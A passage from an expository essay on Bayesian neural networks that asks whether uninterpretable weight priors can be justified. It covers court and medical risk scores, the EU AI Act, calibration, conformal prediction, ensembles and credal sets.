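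A BNN would make the hidden judgement harder to find. In *Adams*, the jurors supplied the prior themselves, so they knew what it was. A network's probability already includes a prior, and neither the expert who presents it nor the lawyer who cross-examines could translate that prior into a number of men. Even an interpretable prior would not answer the court's main objection, which was that the theorem replaced the jury's own way of reasoning.

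### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies many of these systems as "high-risk", which imposes duties on their developers and users. The category includes AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, AI that helps judges establish facts or apply the law, and tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess someone's risk of reoffending. Since February 2025 the Act has banned tools that predict crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits.

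The Act's duties do not mention Bayesian priors, but some affect them. Developers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation that covers the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. A prior that affects a patient's stated risk is arguably one of those choices. The developer could write that every weight has an N(0, 0.149²) prior because this worked best on validation data, but the Act leaves open whether such a reason is enough.

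Developers must also make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and must state how accurate it is. The instructions might satisfy this rule without mentioning the prior, by explaining the 16% through its record, for example that about 16 of every 100 patients given that figure died. The Act does not require an uncertainty estimate for each patient or defendant.

People affected by certain high-risk systems can ask the system's user for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right covers systems used in justice but not medical devices, so a defendant could claim an explanation but the patient's relative could not. The defendant's explanation would cover how the judge used the score, but it need not cover where the score's prior came from.

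Under the Act as adopted, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 August 2026 for uses in justice and on 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Which dates apply depends on whether that change has become law.

### Are Bayesian neural networks in use?

BNNs seem to be mainly research tools in both medicine and the courts. The medical studies by Dusenberry, Yang, Sam and their colleagues all used stored hospital records, and none of the networks helped to treat a patient. The COMPAS experiment by Yang and colleagues also used only stored data. Wisconsin's courts use COMPAS itself, which shows each score as a bar without a range.

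The difficulty of interpreting the prior probably explains little of this. Wisconsin chose COMPAS for its corrections officers in 2012, although the tool's method was secret, and four years later had still not validated it on the state's own population. Wisconsin would probably not have rejected a BNN because the variance of its weights was hard to interpret. Hospitals use ordinary neural networks, for example to read scans, even though doctors cannot interpret those weights.

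Cost and effort are likelier reasons. Chen and colleagues note that probabilistic models in general can take more mental and computational work than other methods, though software is reducing it. The FDA says that complex Bayesian computations leave more room for error and require specialised expertise, which many hospitals lack. Computing power alone is a weaker explanation, since Dusenberry and colleagues' Bayesian network needed far fewer weights than their ensemble. But a hospital that doesn't ask for the uncertainty of individual predictions will compare a BNN with a single ordinary network, which takes less effort to build and scored almost as well in Dusenberry and colleagues' tests.

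Lack of demand for uncertainty estimates may therefore matter more than any defect in the method. The Wisconsin ruling and the AI Act both allow a risk score without a range for the individual, so developers gain little from providing a range. If a regulator required such ranges for diagnostic software and examined them the way the FDA examines drug trials, developers of BNNs would have to explain their priors, and the standard Gaussian prior would become a practical obstacle.

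## Can testing make up for a prior nobody can interpret?

One reply to the difficulty with priors is that a probability gets its meaning from matching outcomes. If about 16% of the patients with a stated risk of 16% die, a doctor has good reason to use the figure, whatever prior produced it. This is the frequentist approach of judging a statistical method by how often it is right over many uses.

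Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, apply this standard to psychology, where many researchers use default priors and few explain how these relate to their beliefs. The usual philosophical defence of Bayesian methods assumes that a prior represents what somebody knows, so it doesn't cover these unexplained defaults. Liu and colleagues recommend judging the results by their long-run performance instead. The standard Gaussian prior on a network's weights is also a default, so their advice applies to BNNs too.

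### Measuring calibration

A network is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. The usual test sorts patients by stated risk and compares each group with what happened:

| Stated risk | Patients | Deaths | Observed rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 36 | 6% | 1 |
| 20% | 300 | 54 | 18% | 2 |
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 10 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients. Here it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2 percentage points. That looks good, although the stated risk for the hundred sickest patients is ten points too high.

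A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless, as Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*. In this hospital 13% of patients died, so a program that gives everyone a 13% risk has a calibration error of zero. Researchers therefore also report scores that reward distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival. Lower is better. The network in the table scores 0.103 and the 13% program scores 0.113.

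None of these averages shows whether the network is wrong about a particular group. The first row of the table could consist of 480 patients with a death rate of 2.5% and 120 patients over eighty with a death rate of 20%, and it would still show a gap of one point. Intervals have the same problem. If a method's 90% intervals contain the true value for 95% of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the total, but for only 70% of the rest, the overall figure is still 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

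A hospital can test each group separately, but small groups give unreliable answers. With 40 patients, a method that truly covers 90% can have a measured coverage anywhere from about 80% to 98%. Liu and colleagues raise the same problem for groups defined by several social identities at once, which are often too small to study.

Outcomes also can't test everything that a BNN reports. In the toy example, the neutral analyst's 16% came with an epistemic variance of 0.014, and whether the patient dies or survives doesn't show if that variance was right. *Progression to the mean* (2026) tests this part of the output for Bayesian clinical models by checking whether each patient's "pseudo-true" risk looks like a random draw from that patient's posterior. It roughly did, but the result depended somewhat on the prior. One family of priors gave posteriors that were slightly too narrow, and a flat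 prior shifted them slightly. A hospital can't run this check on its own patients because it sees only their outcomes, not their true risks.

### Split conformal prediction

A calibration test measures a network's errors, and conformal prediction uses the same kind of test data to account for them. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works with any model. Suppose the hospital's network predicts how many days a patient will stay, and the hospital wants intervals that contain the actual length of stay 90% of the time.

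1. Train the network on some of the patients, with any prior, and set aside 999 others.
2. For each of the 999, compute an error score, such as the difference in days between the predicted and the actual stay.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 900th as the threshold. Say it is 4 days.
4. For a new patient, report every length of stay whose score would be at most 4. If the network predicts 6 days, the interval runs from 2 to 10.

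The interval contains the true length of stay with a probability of at least 90%. The proof assumes only that the new patient and the 999 are exchangeable, meaning that their order of arrival carries no information. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 900/1,000 chance of being among the 900 smallest. In general, with n patients set aside and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that rank is larger than n, the interval must include every possible value to keep the guarantee, so a 90% interval needs at least nine patients to rule out any value.

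Neither the network nor its prior appears in the proof. A bad prior makes the errors larger, so the threshold might be 9 days instead of 4, and doctors would find the intervals less useful. But the intervals would still contain the true value 90% of the time.

The guarantee is an average over patients, so it may not hold for an individual. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *probly*, a paper on a software package for uncertainty estimates, using images that several people had labelled. The spread of those labels gives a rough probability for each label on each image. On images of mouse bone, four conformal methods all covered about 90% of cases overall, but the reported set of labels contained at least 90% of the probability for only 74% to 79% of the images. The method that reached 79% used larger sets, averaging 1.8 labels, compared with 1.5 for the method at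 74%.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a good average can hide complete failure on one outcome. If 8% of patients die, a method that reports "survives" for everyone is right 92% of the time, which meets a 90% target, but it is wrong about every patient who dies. Conformal prediction also does not replace the 16% probability, because it gives the doctor a set of outcomes and no probability to compare with a 20% threshold for intensive monitoring.

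The assumption of exchangeable cases fails under covariate shift. If the network at a second hospital receives results from a laboratory test that the first hospital never recorded, the first hospital's 999 scores do not measure the resulting errors. The second hospital can collect its own scores, but only after its patients' outcomes are known.

### Ensembles without a stated prior

A developer can avoid stating a prior by using a deep ensemble. Bhatt and colleagues rank deep ensembles among the best methods for uncertainty in neural networks and report that they stay calibrated even under distribution shift. They are also among the most computationally demanding, because every network in the ensemble has to be trained and run.

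The advantage of deep ensembles depends on the task. When Hofman and colleagues let models skip the photographs they were least certain how to classify, a single ordinary network was highly competitive. Deep ensembles were clearly better at recognising photographs unlike any in the training data. The researchers also used uncertainty to choose which cases to label next in two tabular datasets, which resemble patient records more than photographs do. Most of the methods did no better there than a single network trained on randomly chosen cases.

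An ensemble has no explicit prior, but its designers still make assumptions. If a laboratory test is always 0 in the training data, ordinary training without weight decay never changes the weight on that input, so each network keeps its random starting value. The members then disagree about a new patient with a nonzero reading. How much they disagree depends on the spread of the starting values, which engineers choose to make training stable. With weight decay, every member ignores the test, as a MAP-trained network does. Neither result is based on medical knowledge, and a doctor would find the training settings behind them no easier to judge than a weight variance.

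### Refitting under several priors

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst refits the model under several priors that are all consistent with what the expert has said, and reports the range of answers. In the toy example, if the doctor will say only that the probability of setting A is between 20% and 50%, the neutral analyst's and the pessimist's answers are the ends of that range. After eight patients, the range includes the 20% threshold for intensive monitoring. After sixteen, the whole range lies below the threshold, so the choice of prior no longer affects the decision.

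The formal version uses credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. The analyst applies Bayes' rule to every prior in a set, instead of to just one, and gets a set of predictions. The analyst doesn't have to fit every prior, because a mixture of two priors gives a prediction between theirs, and *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the lowest and highest probabilities in a credal set always occur at its extreme points. If the analyst lists ten priors, ten fits cover every mixture of them. They don't cover other priors that lie between the ten, however. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4 is not a mixture of Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.45, and its prediction could fall outside their range.

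For networks, the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) tested a credal BNN made up of ten BNNs with Gaussian priors, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3.0. They measured how well the width of its credal sets separated familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, the credal BNN scored 0.89, while a credal set built from ten ordinary networks scored 0.97. When the researchers corrupted images of blood cells, the accuracy of the existing credal methods fell considerably, but their sets grew only slightly.

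The ten standard deviations are the ones a software package suggests, because the original paper on the method gives none, so the test does not show what carefully chosen priors could do. With a standard deviation of 3, the hospital's untrained network would have log-odds with a standard deviation of about 150. Any doctor who saw its simulated patients in a prior predictive check would reject that prior. A range that includes such priors shows how the network behaves under absurd assumptions, which is not useful to a doctor.

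Liu and colleagues object more generally that an analyst can nearly always find a prior extreme enough to overturn a conclusion, so the test's result depends on how extreme a prior the analyst is willing to try. In the toy example, a set of priors that contains every possible split between A and B gives a range of 10% to 40%, however many patients the hospital records. A set can also be too narrow. Cheng and colleagues fixed each prior's scale in advance, so a developer who reported only a comparison like theirs would be offering false reassurance.

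Refitting also takes a lot of computation. Ten priors require ten posteriors, which are easy to compute for a network of 600 weights but impractical to sample accurately for a large one. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) proposes two substitutes that take less computation and avoid averaging over weights when the network is in use. One corresponds to a single prior with several likelihoods, and the other varies the predicted probabilities of a single network. Both save computation by giving up the set of priors, so neither would show a doctor how much the prior matters.

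Löhr and colleagues drop the prior. Their method finds the training cases that resemble the new one and keeps every risk that explains those cases nearly as well as the best-fitting risk does. Suppose the new patient resembles eight earlier ones, one of whom died. If a risk must make those outcomes at least 95% as probable as the best-fitting risk does, which is the setting they used to detect unfamiliar images, the range is 9% to 17%. If half as probable is enough, the range is 3% to 30%. With no similar patients, it is 0 to 100%. The sets of probabilities their method kept grew substantially as the blood-cell images got worse. A doctor can follow this reasoning more easily than a weight prior, but someone still has to choose the cut-off, and the trained network determines which patients count as similar.

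### Does Bayesian uncertainty need frequentist validation?

Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position*, argue that testing can make up for a prior nobody can interpret. They point out that Bayes' rule solves the optimisation problem of fitting the data while staying close to the prior. Nothing in that problem guarantees that the posterior's spread measures uncertainty. They would treat a posterior as a weighted ensemble of models and judge a prior by how often the resulting intervals contain the truth.

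Melev and Kauermann illustrate this with a linear regression that has 20 coefficients and only 30 observations. The true coefficients were scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The priors had a standard deviation of about 1.4 and were centred on whole numbers from −10 to 10. With the worst priors, intervals that were supposed to cover 90% of new observations covered about 50%. They then widened the intervals using 30 further observations, much as conformal prediction would. This restored 90% coverage for priors centred between −5 and 5. For priors centred further from 0, the method broke down numerically. When they left an important variable out of the model, neither the original nor the widened intervals reached 90% coverage.

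A Bayesian could accept nearly all of this. Someone whose prior is centred on 10 is very sure of something false and should expect bad intervals. The ordinary intervals also covered less than 90% with the prior centred on 0, which is more puzzling. That prior is slightly wider than the truth, so exact 90% intervals should cover at least 90% on average. This shortfall probably comes from the numerical approximation or from averaging only ten runs.

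The strongest objection to choosing a weight prior because its intervals pass a test is that the analyst gets a reliable procedure but no longer has a belief to act on. *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* (2026) explains that a person whose prior represents their real beliefs can use it to decide rationally how to act. Default priors, priors estimated from the data and priors chosen for their coverage generally can't be justified this way when data are limited.

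Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, criticise the frequentist guarantee because it averages over sets of test data that nobody has collected. A hospital has only one set. If that set contains 999 patients, the true coverage is usually between 88% and 92%, but if it contains nine, there is a 13% chance that the true coverage is below 80%. In one of their simulations, which used ten test cases, a standard extension of conformal prediction exceeded its permitted error in 21% of 10,000 trials. In an experiment on photographs with 1,000 test cases, it did so in 44% of trials. The guarantee still held in both experiments because it limits only the average error across trials.

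Snell and Griffiths's remedy is Bayesian but needs no stated prior. The 999 sorted scores divide future patients into 1,000 groups. Conformal prediction uses the fact that each group contains one thousandth of the patients on average. Snell and Griffiths treat every division into 1,000 shares as equally probable and choose a threshold that is high enough with 95% probability. For the hospital, this moves the threshold from the 900th score to about the 915th. On the photographs, the failure rate fell from 44% to 5%, while the average set grew from 2.9 labels to 3.0.

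They support their case with a remark by Jaynes that an astronaut wants to know the odds for "this vehicle", not for an imaginary population of similar ones. Their method only partly meets that need. Its result applies to the hospital's actual test data but still averages over all future patients, while a patient, like the astronaut, wants to know the odds in their own case.

Some tests that sound frequentist do not examine the prior at all. A developer can draw weights from the prior, simulate patients, train on them and confirm that 95% intervals cover 95% of the simulated values. This shows that the software computes correctly, but even the N(0, 10²) prior on a patient's log-odds would pass, because the simulated patients are generated from it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes this coverage, which is averaged over the prior, from coverage at a fixed true value.

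Many statisticians now combine the two approaches. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that Bayesian prediction intervals may miss their stated coverage, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (2026) describes methods that build conformal scores from a Bayesian model's predictions. For example, the hospital could divide each error by the standard deviation the BNN predicts for that patient. If the threshold is 2, a patient with a standard deviation of 2 days gets an interval of ±4 days, and one with 4 days gets ±8. The test guarantees the average coverage. But the BNN's standard deviations determine which patients get the wide intervals, and where the data are thin, those standard deviations come from the prior.

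If a network has few parameters and their meanings are clear, its designers can both state a prior and test the network. Wasserman and Mateos (2024), in *Graph Structure Learning with Interpretable Bayesian Neural Networks*, built a small BNN that infers which items in a dataset are connected. One parameter controls how many connections it finds, so they could base its prior on knowledge about the expected number of connections. In a test on share prices, the network's uncertainty estimates had a correlation of 0.70 with its errors. They did this by designing the network around a known mathematical problem, and a hospital predicting deaths has no such problem to start from.

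### Cases with no outcomes to test against

With enough outcomes, testing can show whether a prior makes predictions worse. A hospital needs about 145 similar patients for an 80% chance of detecting that a stated risk of 16% should have been 25%. A large hospital will easily find 145 patients whose stated risk is near 16%, but not 145 with the same rare combination of conditions. If it has twelve and one of them dies, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.2% to 38%, so both the neutral and the pessimistic analyst's estimates would pass the test. Testing is therefore weakest for patients with rare combinations of conditions, whose predictions depend most on the prior.

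Acting on a prediction can also prevent the outcome that would have tested it. If doctors move a patient to intensive monitoring because the predicted risk is high and the patient survives, nobody can tell whether the prediction was too high or the monitoring worked. The problem is worse in court. A defendant kept in prison because of a high score cannot be rearrested, so the people the score harms most provide no evidence that it was wrong.

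Without outcome data, someone has to decide how cautious to be. Löhr and colleagues show this with a simulated car that can take a safe detour or a shortcut through hazards, where about 27% of drives end in a crash. The car learns only from a fixed set of records, which include few observations of the hazards. One planner was designed to avoid bad outcomes but relied on the single best estimate of the risk. While the records contained no crash, that estimate was zero, so the planner took the shortcut. The planner with credal sets never crashed. It treated a high crash rate as possible until the records ruled it out. Nobody could have learned from the records that this was the right choice until they included a crash.
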